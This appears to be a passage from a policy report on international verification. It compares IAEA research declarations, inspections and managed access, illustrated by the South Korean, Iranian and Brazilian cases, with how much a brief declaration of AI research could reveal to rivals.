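If the answer does not settle the matter, the Agency can ask to visit. It does not routinely visit every laboratory on the list. The secretariat's 1996 outline provided for access to resolve questions, and under the Protocol the Agency must not verify declarations "mechanistically or systematically". At a research laboratory outside a nuclear site, inspectors need a question or an inconsistency before they can ask to come in. The comparison at headquarters is therefore more important, because it produces the question.

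Research entries probably also affect how closely the Agency watches a state. Its analysts estimate how long the state would need to obtain roughly a bomb's worth of material by each possible route, and group the routes by whether they would take up to two years, two to five years, or longer. The Agency gives more attention to the shorter routes. The analysts also periodically reassess the state's ability to develop enrichment, reactors and reprocessing, and a list of current research projects is obvious evidence for that assessment, even without any results.

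Visits under the Protocol are fairly rare. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*, the Agency carried out 183 complementary accesses that year and 140 the year before, out of roughly 3,000 verification activities in the field each year. As of 30 June 2025, 144 states had a protocol in force and 47 had a safeguards agreement but no protocol, according to the IAEA. Guinea and Somalia have since brought theirs into force, according to a June 2026 EU statement to the Board of Governors. If the number of visits is still near its 2018 level, the Agency averages little more than one visit a year for each state with a protocol.

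### South Korea's laser experiments

According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), inspectors asked in December 2002 and again in April 2003 to visit the laser centre of the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) in Daejeon. South Korea refused both times. After its protocol entered into force on 19 February 2004, it let them in that March, but it would not allow environmental sampling until it had submitted its first declaration, which was due in mid-August. It still maintained that its research on laser enrichment used no nuclear material.

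On 23 August, in connection with the declaration, South Korea told the Agency that this was untrue. KAERI scientists had enriched uranium with lasers in early 2000. They had started with 3.5 kilograms of natural uranium metal and produced about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium, far too little for a weapon. The enrichment averaged 10.2 per cent but reached 77 per cent, not far below what weapons designers want. The government said it had discovered the experiments only in June.

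Inspectors arrived a week later and returned in September and November. They concluded that KAERI had apparently run at least ten related experiments between 1993 and 2000, including earlier tests that evaporated uranium and measured how it absorbed light. By November the Agency had a list of undeclared work going back more than 20 years, most of which it had learned about in other ways.

| Undeclared work | Date | What brought it to light |
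|---|---|---|
| Laser enrichment | 2000, with related tests from 1993 | The government's disclosure in August 2004, after the Agency had asked to visit the laboratory |
| Production of about 154 kg of uranium metal | 1980s | Inspections in 2004, when the Agency was tracing the uranium used in the laser experiments |
| Plutonium separation | 1982 | Environmental samples, which first revealed traces in 1997 |
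| Chemical enrichment | 1979–1981 | An Agency enquiry based on open sources |

The first declaration thus contributed directly to only one of the four disclosures. Even in that case, the research article did not require South Korea to disclose the experiments, because they had ended four years earlier and had used uranium. South Korea should have reported them under its 1975 safeguards agreement, and the breaches the Agency listed were of that agreement.

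The Protocol gave inspectors access to a building that South Korea had kept closed, and set a date after which they could expect to take samples there. A government in that position has a strong reason to find out what its scientists did and correct its account before a laboratory in Austria analyzes the samples. The Agency did not say that this was South Korea's motive, but the sequence of events is consistent with it.

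Preparing a declaration also makes a government ask its own laboratories what they have done. KAERI did not tell the science ministry about the experiment until late June 2004, according to the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures*. By then officials had under two months left to complete the declaration, so they may well have been asking every institute about its work. Or KAERI may have told the ministry because the inspectors' visit in March had alarmed it. Either way, the experiments became known after the Protocol took effect, and two polite requests before then had failed.

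### Iran's missing centrifuge

In Iran, the Agency found an omission from a declaration that the government had presented as complete. On 21 October 2003, Iran, whose enrichment programme was already under investigation, sent the Agency a letter that it described as covering all its nuclear activities and giving a complete history of its centrifuge research. The letter was not a declaration under the Additional Protocol, which Iran signed that December. Iran submitted its first Protocol declarations on 21 May 2004.

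The letter covered Iran's work on the P-1, an early European centrifuge design, but left out the more advanced P-2, which has a rotor of very strong steel. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004), the Agency's investigations, which included talks with former Iranian officials and verification work in other countries, led it to suspect that Iran had P-2 drawings. It asked Iran about them in early January 2004, and on 20 January Iran acknowledged that it had received drawings from foreign sources in 1994.

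In 1999 or 2000, Iran's atomic energy organisation had also hired a private company in Tehran to develop the machine. The company's owner told inspectors he thought Iran could not make the steel cylinders the design called for. The company had therefore made seven shorter rotors from carbon composite and tested them mechanically, without nuclear material.

The Agency had missed this kind of work in Iraq. Iran first said that it had been short of time and had neglected to include the P-2. In February it added that only the Additional Protocol, not its safeguards agreement, required it to report the information. The second argument was at least plausible for mechanical tests without uranium, which the Protocol's research article adds a duty to report.

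However, Iran had called its chronology complete, so the Agency could hold Iran to that claim. The director general called the omission of the P-2 work "a matter of serious concern", and in March the Board deplored it. Neither had to show that Iran wanted the P-2 for a bomb, or to settle whether the old agreement covered rotor tests. If the Protocol had been in force and Iran had left the project out of its research declaration, the Agency could have named the article Iran had breached.

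The duty to declare did not uncover the P-2 project, but Iran's statements became useful once inspectors had something to compare them with. Iran had told the IAEA that it had made all its P-2 components in Iran, in the company's own workshop. By the time of the director general's report of 1 June 2004, the IAEA had learned from Iran that the country had imported some magnets from Asian suppliers and that a workshop on a military site had made the rotors.

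The company had also asked a European intermediary about buying 4,000 magnets suitable for P-2 centrifuges, and mentioned larger orders to come. Iran said the intermediary never delivered any, and the company's owner said he had mentioned the larger orders to attract the supplier. The Agency asked how the purchasing efforts fitted a small research programme. It could ask this without seeing a rotor drawing, because a project with seven rotors would have little use for 4,000 magnets.

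Iran said it had acquired the drawings in 1995 (a year later than it had first stated) but had not started work on the P-2 until 2001. The Agency's centrifuge experts wondered why a country with Iran's abilities would have paid for the drawings and then left them unused for six years. They also doubted that the company could have bought parts, made the components and tested them in under a year, as Iran claimed. A research entry with a start date and a short account of progress would have been enough for them to raise both points.

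In a correction issued on 18 June 2004, the IAEA wrote that it had often needed to ask more than once for information about the P-2, and that the information had sometimes been incomplete and still lacked "the necessary clarity".

### The trail that nuclear research leaves

Inspectors made progress in South Korea and Iran because the research had left physical evidence. In Seoul, two particles from a shielded chamber pointed to a plutonium experiment 15 years earlier. In Daejeon, KAERI had dismantled its laser apparatus, but inspectors could still examine, seal and sample the major parts and visit the companies that had made laser components. The inspectors also modelled the apparatus on a computer and found it consistent with the reported enrichment levels. In Iran, they took samples at workshops and traced imported magnets.

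A coarse entry is enough for fuel-cycle research largely because it gets inspectors to the right building, where they can learn much of the rest from what they find. If a state has declared a laser laboratory, for example, the Agency can find out whether uranium has been in the room without being told the laser's wavelength.

Some kinds of research leave better evidence than others. Uranium and plutonium leave traces that chemists can detect decades later. Mechanical work on centrifuges leaves workshops, purchase orders and unusual parts, but nothing as distinctive as a uranium particle. In June 2004, when Iran had declared nine sites that made centrifuge components, the IAEA warned that such production was "inherently difficult to verify". The Agency wrote that it could check the declared sites more intensively, but could not offer the same kind of assurance as for nuclear material. It also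 wrote that it needed to balance the cost of further checks against their benefit.

Computer studies leave the least. The IAEA wants states to declare simulations and feasibility studies that serve the development of the fuel cycle, yet an inspector who visits a team of programmers may see only desks and screens. In practice, the Agency depends on the state's honesty here, or on someone who talks. It can accept this because a simulated centrifuge enriches nothing. A government that wants enriched uranium must eventually build real machines and feed uranium into them, and the Agency then has another chance to notice. (AI research also happens largely on computers, and it is less clear that it has a later stage this visible.)

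Physical evidence can also disappear. In 1994, South Korea dismantled the three laboratories capable of making uranium metal. Ten years later, its records matched what it told inspectors, but with the laboratories gone, the IAEA could not confirm how much metal they had produced. Inspectors are likely to find more at a laboratory if an entry leads them to it sooner.

### What a coarse entry misses

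An accurate description of one project can conceal another. South Korea said that its uranium experiments were part of a broader project to separate stable isotopes of elements such as gadolinium and ytterbium. If KAERI had described the project in 1999 as "laser separation of stable isotopes", the description would have been true, but nobody could have inferred from it that the same equipment would soon be enriching uranium. The project might not even have needed an entry, because the article on research covers the enrichment of nuclear material, and gadolinium is not nuclear material.

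A longer description would hardly have helped, because people who were concealing the uranium would have left it out of that too. Sampling or an informant could have exposed the experiments. The problem remained after the investigation, because South Korea continued its stable isotope programme, reused some of the dismantled equipment in it, and was developing lasers that the Agency thought could be suitable for uranium enrichment.

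General descriptions also reveal little about how well a method works. Iran had told the Agency that its laser equipment could enrich uranium to 3 per cent and slightly beyond. In May 2004, Iran showed the Agency's experts laboratory reports of average enrichment of 8 to 9 per cent, with about 15 per cent in some samples. The quantities were tiny, but the difference affects any estimate of how far the programme had progressed. An entry at programme or project level doesn't have to include such figures, so the Agency has to know enough to ask for them.

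Finally, a state can leave a site off its declarations. In 2019, the IAEA asked Iran about possible undeclared material and activities and shared the detailed information behind its questions. In 2019 and 2020, inspectors carried out complementary access at three undeclared locations, Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan (IAEA, 2025). They found man-made uranium particles at all three, and in 2025 the director general told the Board that the Agency had been seeking explanations ever since. Under the Protocol, inspectors could ask about these places and enter them, but they had not learned of the places from Iran's declarations.

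Because of such cases, the Agency does not treat a full set of declarations as proof that nothing is missing. It evaluates everything it knows about a state before drawing what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material there remains in peaceful use. According to the EU's statement of June 2026, the Agency had drawn this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63, nearly half of those with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a protocol in force. Being among the 63 does not imply guilt, since some of these states brought their protocols into force only recently, and in Ukraine the war has kept inspectors from verifying some of the declared material.

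## Getting more detail while protecting the technology

When a research entry leaves something unclear, the Agency can question the state in writing, consult its government and finally send inspectors to the laboratory. Each step yields more detail, but only on the point in doubt. The state therefore doesn't have to answer every possible question in the entry itself.

### Questions in writing

Article 2.c of the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1997) requires a state to provide, on request, "amplifications or clarifications" of anything in its declaration, "in so far as relevant for the purpose of safeguards". According to the IAEA's 2016 guidance, an amplification adds information, while a clarification resolves a question about what the state has already sent. The state answers by revising the relevant line of its declaration, which the IAEA expects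 it to be able to do within 30 days.

Suppose again that Uratopia reports exporting a system for vaporising uranium metal to Ruritania. If the Agency asks, Ruritania has 60 days to confirm the import. The Agency might also ask whether Central Laser Research, the private firm working on lasers for the atomic method, has the system and how it plans to use it. Ruritania adds one sentence to the firm's entry to declare that the firm has the system and will use it from March to test its equipment on vaporised gadolinium. The Agency now knows where the system is. It can also check the claim about gadolinium, because a firm that vaporises only gadolinium should have no uranium on its walls.

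The revised entry still contains no laser frequencies. If the Agency asked for them, Ruritania could object that they are not relevant, since it has already declared that the firm is developing the lasers for uranium. But the Protocol does not define relevance, so the Agency might not accept the objection.

Article 2.c is less useful when an entry is missing. If the Agency doubts that a declaration is complete, or finds an inconsistency in it, Article 4.d requires it to give the state a chance to explain before asking for access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. The Agency may not draw any conclusion until the state has had that chance. Many inconsistencies are probably clerical, like the contradictory dates in ONR's sample entries, and an explanation can settle those without anybody seeing the laboratory.

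The evidence behind a question can come from anywhere. South Korea tried to narrow this during the negotiations, as Rosenthal and colleagues report. Where a state had declared no nuclear material at a place, South Korea wanted the Agency to take environmental samples only if the state's own information or an earlier visit had raised a question. The secretariat objected that this would rule out open sources, and no other country supported the proposal. (Open sources later led the Agency to one of South Korea's own undeclared experiments.)

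### At the laboratory

Before complementary access to a laboratory outside a nuclear site, the Agency must give at least 24 hours' written notice, stating its reasons and the activities it plans. A government that cannot provide access, perhaps because a private owner refuses, must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the Agency by other means. The government does not have this alternative for a laboratory on a nuclear site, such as Ruritania's building RA-18. If inspectors are already going to the site for another inspection, the Agency can give as little as two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances.

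Several governments wanted more warning. Algeria asked for at least 36 hours at every location, and Egypt and Syria for 48. The secretariat pointed to its field trials, in which inspectors already at a location reached other places on the site within 15 minutes in 34 of 35 cases. A day's notice gives a laboratory enough time to lock away drawings and cover a machine, but probably not to remove every particle of uranium from a room. It therefore helps laboratories protect trade secrets more than it helps them hide cheating.

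At a research laboratory outside a nuclear site, inspectors may look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors, and examine production and shipping records that matter for safeguards. The IAEA says that looking around includes taking photographs. The list does not include laboratory notebooks, test results or computer files, so a visit mostly gives the IAEA physical evidence. Even so, an engineer who sees an open centrifuge can learn something about its dimensions and materials, and a photograph would let others do the same.

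### What a state may keep out of sight

Managed access addresses this problem. Under Article 7, a state may request it to avoid spreading proliferation-sensitive information, to keep the site safe and physically protected, or to protect commercial secrets. The Agency must then make arrangements with the state, such as a route through the building that avoids certain rooms. These arrangements must still allow the Agency to do what is necessary to provide "credible assurance of the absence of undeclared nuclear material and activities" at that location.

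A state can warn the Agency in its declaration that part of a laboratory may need managed access. ONR's sample entry includes such a warning. South Africa had objected that requiring these warnings would be impractical, because no government could keep the information up to date for every building. The final text makes the warnings optional.

Negotiators argued mostly about the reasons a state could give.

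| Proposed reason | Who proposed it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, and proprietary or commercially sensitive information | The secretariat | Accepted |
| Physical protection (guarding against theft or attack) | Belgium | Accepted |
| Proliferation-sensitive information | Germany | Accepted |
| National security | Australia | Dropped, after Australia itself called the wording open to various interpretations |
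| "Classified" information | Germany | Rejected |
| "Confidential or restricted" information | Mexico | Not adopted |

In July 1996 Germany recalled that it had agreed with the United States, Britain and the Netherlands in the late 1950s to keep centrifuge technology for enrichment classified. It called this one of the most effective non-proliferation measures ever taken, and did not want inspections to undo it.

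Germany wanted managed access to be mandatory, but the secretariat thought it inappropriate to insist that states accept it. As a result, a government that is careless, or proud of its centrifuges, may show inspectors more than they need to see, and Article 7 gives other governments no way to prevent this.

The word "classified" drew a different objection. Governments decide for themselves what to classify, and the Netherlands warned that a state could apply the label to whatever it wanted. Germany offered to reconsider if the text covered security in some other way, and the chairman found a general feeling that the word was inadvisable.

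The accepted reasons still leave the state considerable discretion. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the state decides which items are, for example, commercially sensitive, while the Agency decides which activities are necessary. Greece wanted to write the Agency's authority into the text, but the chairman thought delegates already understood it. An operator can therefore cover a machine without proving it is valuable. But if the cover prevents inspectors from finding out whether the room has contained uranium, the operator has to offer them another way to find out.

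Germany also doubted that anyone could establish the absence of something. The secretariat replied that it did not claim it could do this for a whole country, but that it should be possible at a specific location. The United States proposed adding "credible" before "assurance", which also made clear that the Agency did not need certainty.

Managed access limits what inspectors see on a visit, but it does not reduce what a state has to declare. Rosenthal and colleagues find the text and the negotiating record unambiguous on this point. A government with a secret rotor workshop must still give the workshop's address and describe the research there in general terms. Managed access should not reduce what the government has to say in answer to follow-up questions either, since Article 2 also covers those answers.

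The declaration therefore needs its own protection, and most of that protection comes from the word "general" in Article 2, which sets a low standard of detail. If Article 2 had asked for rotor designs, a state could not have used managed access under Article 7 to withhold them.

### Seeing the pipes but not the centrifuges

Inspectors' experience of working around secret machines comes mostly from commercial centrifuge plants. These plants hold uranium, so inspectors visit them under ordinary safeguards agreements and don't need Article 7. But the operators also worry about revealing their technology.

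An operator could misuse a centrifuge enrichment plant by diverting declared uranium, by secretly enriching extra uranium to the usual level, or by enriching uranium beyond the declared maximum. To do any of this, it would have to falsify its accounts, bring in or take out uranium unnoticed, or change how the plant runs, for example by connecting the cascades differently. Inspectors can look for signs of these actions in records, cylinders, valves and pipes without knowing what is inside a centrifuge.

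The Hexapartite Safeguards Project, an international effort of the early 1980s, developed the first model approach. The IAEA verifies the plant's uranium stock once a year and makes further visits to check what has gone in and out. According to its guidance for designers of enrichment plants, the IAEA aims to have all receipts and shipments available for checking and to verify at least 20 per cent of the flow, selected at random.

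Inspectors also enter the centrifuge halls, under an arrangement called "limited frequency unannounced access". The visits are infrequent, so inspectors get few chances to study the technology. They are also unannounced, so an operator who has altered the pipes has little time to put them back.

In the hall, inspectors may follow a fixed route that keeps the sensitive parts of the machines, such as the rotors, out of view. They look for new valves, places where someone could withdraw gas, undeclared pipes, and changes in the connections between machines. They also take measurements without opening the equipment. Since 1996, the Agency has used environmental samples from these halls to detect enrichment above the declared level.

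The guidance suggests dividing activities in the hall into those that inspectors carry out, those they may watch and those the operator should conceal. Designers may consider curtains or covers only if keeping inspectors out of an area would not protect the secret well enough. This is presumably because a curtain beside the pipes could also hide a valve. Where pipes have to run through a closed space, designers can include access panels with alarms that alert the Agency if anyone opens them.

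At a state's request, the Agency will also examine particularly sensitive design information, such as drawings, on the state's premises instead of taking it to Vienna. An enrichment plant can store these drawings in a controlled area under both IAEA and state seals, so that inspectors can consult them again and tell if anyone has tampered with the store.

In early 2004 Brazil refused to give inspectors full visual access to its enrichment plant at Resende, which was still under construction. Agency officials who visited said that walls and coverings hid some of the equipment, according to NTI, an American non-profit organisation. Brazil admitted covering part of it, saying it was protecting proprietary technology. According to the magazine Brazzil, the operator's press office said inspectors could see only sampling points, connections and pipes.

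Those are much the same things that inspectors look for under the Hexapartite approach, but the Agency asked to see more of the centrifuges so that it could be sure about the nuclear material, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005). Brazilian officials said that their process was at least 25 per cent more efficient than others, TerraDaily reported. The covers also led some observers to speculate that Brazil was hiding an ability to enrich uranium for weapons, which Brazil vehemently denied.

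In October, Brazil agreed to show more of the plant, and the Agency reportedly stopped asking for unrestricted access. This account comes from Odair Gonçalves, the head of Brazil's nuclear commission, who had an interest in presenting the outcome as a fair bargain. He also said an agreement on the plant's design was the basis for a deal on inspections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brazil, IAEA Reportedly Reach Pact*. Agency technicians had visited in mid-November to verify that design, and the Agency then accepted the inspection arrangements.

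It later felt it had the access it needed, according to an AFP report in the Mail & Guardian. In December 2025, ABACC, the joint Brazilian-Argentine safeguards agency, trained six of its own inspectors and six from the IAEA to inspect Brazil's enrichment plants. Part of the course took place at Resende.

The compromise was possible because most of the secret was inside the machines and much of the evidence was outside them. (With software, the secret and the evidence may be in the same file.)

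### How well the Agency keeps secrets

The Agency must protect whatever its inspectors learn. The standard safeguards agreement already forbade it to publish this information or pass it to any state, organisation or person. It could give specific information only to the Board of Governors and to staff with a need to know, and only when safeguards required it. Governments expected to tell the Agency much more under the Protocol, so they wanted a firmer promise to protect it.

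In July 1996, Japan complained that the secretariat's draft promised "a stringent regime" for handling secrets but contained no mechanism for protecting them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a 1993 treaty that allows inspectors into chemical plants, has an annex on confidentiality, with principles, measures and procedures. The secretariat agreed that the article needed more detail. It said it was considering better physical protection for information and penalty clauses like those under the Convention, and that all its staff already took an oath.

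Other governments wanted more protection against leaks. Spain asked for the Protocol to spell out the Agency's responsibility if information leaked. Germany wanted every member state to treat a leak by an Agency employee as a breach of its own secrecy laws, and South Korea proposed an independent commission of a few states to check that inspectors followed the rules. Brazil argued for giving the Agency less information, because it would be difficult to prosecute inspectors who talked after leaving the Agency. Rosenthal and colleagues do not link Brazil's argument to research descriptions.

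Article 15 largely follows Japan's written proposal for rules on handling information, employing staff and dealing with breaches. The Board approves the rules and reviews them periodically. The article does not include the Spanish, German or South Korean ideas. The secretariat had argued that practical measures would need constant updating and should stay out of the Protocol. The Protocol therefore does not specify what would happen to an inspector who leaked a government's secrets, and the secretariat and the Board decide that separately.

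Spain told the committee in 1996 that the Agency had never had a problem with confidentiality, and Rosenthal and colleagues wrote in January 2010 that they knew of no violation. This is encouraging, but a leak can go unnoticed, since a firm that got a rival's centrifuge design from an inspector would have good reason to keep quiet. The 2010 statement also doesn't cover anything that happened later.

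The small amount of information the Agency takes away may also partly explain why there were no known violations up to 2010. Under the standard agreement, it may require only the minimum information it needs for its work. If a plant's most sensitive drawings stay on site, nobody can leak them from the Agency's files in Vienna.

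## How much a short description of AI research can reveal

A short description may reveal far more about an AI method than about a centrifuge. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, spoke at a public event held by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, in March 2025. He said that many of the industry's algorithmic secrets are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" (transcript of *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*).

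Amodei was asking the US government to help protect AI companies from Chinese spies, so he had a reason to stress how easy their secrets are to steal. His figure is still plausible. Suppose a developer plans a $200 million training run, then finds a change to the method that gives the same result with half the compute. The change would save $100 million on that first run, and it might take only a few lines of code.

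But a research declaration would leave out those lines. It might say "work on better optimisers", an optimiser being the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training. Even a very short secret can be hard to guess from its topic. A coarse declaration reveals much only if a rival can quickly work out the rest from the topic, or at most from the central idea.

### What the secrets are worth

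Researchers cannot observe algorithmic progress directly, so they usually estimate it as the improvement that extra compute does not explain. Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put the results of many tests on one scale of capability, so that researchers could compare models with no tests in common. In its summary of the work, the research organisation Epoch AI reports that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year.

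At that rate, two years after a government capped the compute allowed for each training run, developers could stay under the cap and match a model that had once needed 36 times as much compute. Scher and Thiergart (2024) therefore list algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of checking an AI agreement in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

Anthropic's leaders say much the same about their own models. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, fewer than outsiders had assumed. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), reported McCandlish as accepting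 that publishing even this figure helps competitors. They now know that a leading model needs less compute than they thought, and that better methods than theirs may therefore exist.

The best evidence that a mere description of research can be sensitive comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information from the published findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR found it hard even to describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

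Even so, METR described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, either in a table or in the text. Some descriptions were presumably vaguer than METR would have liked. They suggest that a coarse account of AI research is usually possible, but that some projects are hard to describe without either revealing too much or saying almost nothing.

### Four months from o1 to R1

The best-known case of fast replication in AI began on 12 September 2024, when the American company OpenAI released a preview of its model o1. People call o1 a reasoning model because it writes out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers.

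The change of method raised capability more than a large improvement in pretraining did. In figures from Kaplan's post that the Japanese site oaoage reproduces in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), o1 scores 142.5 on an index of capability, against 127 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. Yet the two models have about the same pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, a later model that predicts text much better than either, scores only 137.

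DeepSeek, a Chinese company, previewed its own reasoning model on 20 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI previewed o1. It released the finished model, R1, on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after the o1 preview.

OpenAI had told its rivals fairly little. It announced that it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, and that results improved with more of this training and with more time to reason before answering. It did not disclose the training data, the exact algorithm or how answers were rewarded. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons. The announcement was about as detailed as Ruritania's entry for its laser project, although it came with a working product that anyone could try.

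DeepSeek's paper on R1 credits OpenAI with being first to improve reasoning in this way. It also reports that DeepSeek tried two more elaborate approaches, grading each step of the model's reasoning and searching through a tree of possible steps, and that both failed. DeepSeek succeeded by giving a strong existing model problems in mathematics and programming whose answers a computer could check, and rewarding correct answers. That description would fit in a declaration, and a competitor who had read it in early 2024 could have skipped the two failed approaches.

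R1 is therefore good evidence that an idea can spread quickly, but OpenAI's announcement helped a rival, DeepSeek, that was already working in the right area and had nearly everything else it needed. In February 2024, seven months before o1, DeepSeek had published a reinforcement-learning method for mathematical reasoning that it later used for R1. It also had its own large model to train. Amodei told his CFR audience that DeepSeek, like the American companies, had spent billions on research around its models and had roughly as many chips as they did. He was estimating a competitor's resources while arguing for export controls.

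Other companies seem to have needed longer to get the full benefit. By March 2025, Anthropic had made a reasoning model too, and Amodei acknowledged that the innovation had come first from OpenAI. But the pseudonymous commentator nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts begun in 2024, points out that only OpenAI's models began to improve faster in 2024, at roughly double the previous pace. Anthropic's models sped up similarly about a year later, in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects that this happened because Anthropic had only then learned to use the same technique on a large scale. Many people credit AI coding tools instead. If nostalgebraist is right, a company with plenty of money and talent knew the idea for a year before it got most of the benefit.

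A broader measure, how fast followers catch up, is even less settled. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025, much faster than Epoch AI's sixfold estimate. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the result depends on a few unusually inefficient models. Matching such a model with less compute is easy and need not involve anyone's secrets.

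### Ideas that pay off only at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which ideas had made AI training more efficient. According to an earlier estimate, better methods made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The team took a small modern model, undid well-known improvements and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same quality. Individually, most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Together they made training 7.9 times as efficient as it was with an older design, while multiplying their separate effects would have predicted 21.7 times.

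The team looked for ideas whose benefit grows with model size, and found two. One was the switch from the LSTM, which reads text in sequence, to the transformer, which compares all the words in a passage with one another. Nearly all current language models are based on the transformer. To reach a modest level of quality, a transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM. To reach a higher level, it needed 29 times less. The team extrapolated to the compute of a notable 2023 model and estimated a factor of 352.

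The other idea concerned how to use a compute budget. Developers had been putting most of any increase into larger models, until a 2022 study found that they should increase model size and training data in equal proportion. This contributed a factor of 3.7. Everything else in the reconstruction contributed a factor of only about 2.6, bringing the total gain to roughly 3,360. Because the gains multiply, the team compared them on a logarithmic scale, on which the two big ideas account for 88 per cent of the total.

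This strongly supports the single-idea claim, because each of the two ideas can be stated in one sentence. "Use a transformer instead of an LSTM" would have been an extremely valuable entry in a research declaration in early 2017.

But the sentence would have been much more useful to some readers than to others, because a rival needs a great deal of compute to benefit from an idea of this kind. A developer using 10^16 operations, a trivial amount today, might have gained only a factor of 20 from a decade of new algorithms, less than the factor of 32 it could have expected from faster chips over the same period.

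A rival also needs compute to recognise an important idea. Gundlach and colleagues warn that such an idea may look modest, or even harmful, in a small test. Davidson (2026) illustrates this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model processes each piece of text. In his example, the design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. A firm that tries it on a small model might reasonably decide that a 10 per cent gain isn't worth pursuing.

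Suppose the firm then reads in a declaration that a respected competitor has moved the same idea from small models to its largest. The firm now has good reason to think the idea passed a test that it lacks the compute to run on every candidate. The need to test at large scale protects an idea from readers without much compute, but it also makes a hint more valuable to the few who have enough. A project's declared stage may therefore be more sensitive than its topic.

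The factor of 352 is extrapolated from experiments in which the largest model had 29 million parameters (internal numbers), which is tiny by current standards, and a small error in the measured trend would change the result considerably. The team's total differs from the earlier estimate of 22,000 by a factor of about 6.5, and the work covers nothing after 2023. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past gains favoured large models, but suggests that researchers may have found ideas of that kind because they were scaling up at the time. Under an agreement that limited compute, researchers might look for ideas that work on small models, which would be useful to many more readers.

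### The skill that stays behind

Sociologists call the unwritten part of know-how tacit knowledge. For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American nuclear weapons designers, who said they relied on judgement built up over years of comparing computer predictions with test explosions. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if a generation of designers retired without training successors, the world could partly lose the ability to build nuclear weapons, even if all the documents survived.

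The Soviet Union's first bomb shows how little a description may achieve by itself. The spy Klaus Fuchs had given Soviet scientists a detailed account of the American plutonium bomb, far more than any declaration would contain. They still needed about four years after the war to test a copy, longer than the original wartime project had taken. Some of that time went into building reactors and producing plutonium, so the delay does not measure missing skill alone, but a rival would still have to do that work after reading the secret.

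AI researchers have tacit knowledge too. Gundlach and colleagues describe the "fickle nature" of a model's settings, such as how large a step the optimiser takes. They found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer trained with one older optimiser on batches of more than 128 examples. Researchers believed for years that this optimiser was much worse than its main competitor, until a study found that the right settings almost closed the gap. Someone who read only the name of the method could have tried it, failed and wrongly concluded that it didn't work.

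A short description also leaves out know-how about data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined published model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from each of those years, and trained small models on the combinations. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. The best datasets came from collecting pages across the internet and filtering them, sometimes with a classifier, a second AI model that predicted which pages would help. "We filter our data with a classifier" conveys the principle, but a rival still has to build the filter and discover what it should keep.

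These experiments were small, and Patel and Han think careful filtering may matter less for large models, which can handle more poor text. They also think model research mainly contributed by preventing failures that appear only as models and computer clusters grow, which made very large training runs possible. They therefore consider efficiency the wrong measure of what the research achieved. Preventing such failures takes many small fixes, which no single sentence would convey.

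Still, tacit knowledge probably protects AI research less than it protects weapons design. A developer can test a change to a model in hours or days, while a weapons designer might wait months for a test. Much AI know-how also exists as code, which people can copy perfectly, and researchers take the rest with them when they change jobs. Amodei helped develop two of OpenAI's early language models before he and several colleagues left to found Anthropic.

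### Pointing a rival at the right area

A description can help a rival even if it leaves out the idea itself. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes several ways true information can do harm. Detailed data, such as the blueprint of a bomb, is dangerous because somebody can follow it. A general idea can be dangerous without the data, because a capable reader can work out the details. Bostrom includes among such ideas the knowledge that something is possible, which may persuade others to attempt it.

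He treats attention as a separate hazard. Someone who wants to do harm has countless methods to choose from and doesn't know which are worth pursuing. Drawing attention to a few especially promising ones shortens the search, even if they are already public.

The same reasoning applies to an honest competitor. Any AI researcher could list a hundred plausible ways to improve a model, most of which have appeared in published papers. The valuable information is which ones a leading laboratory has chosen to fund. An entry such as "reinforcement learning for mathematical reasoning" would have contained no new idea in early 2024, when DeepSeek had already published work on the subject, but it could still have led a competitor to shift money toward it.

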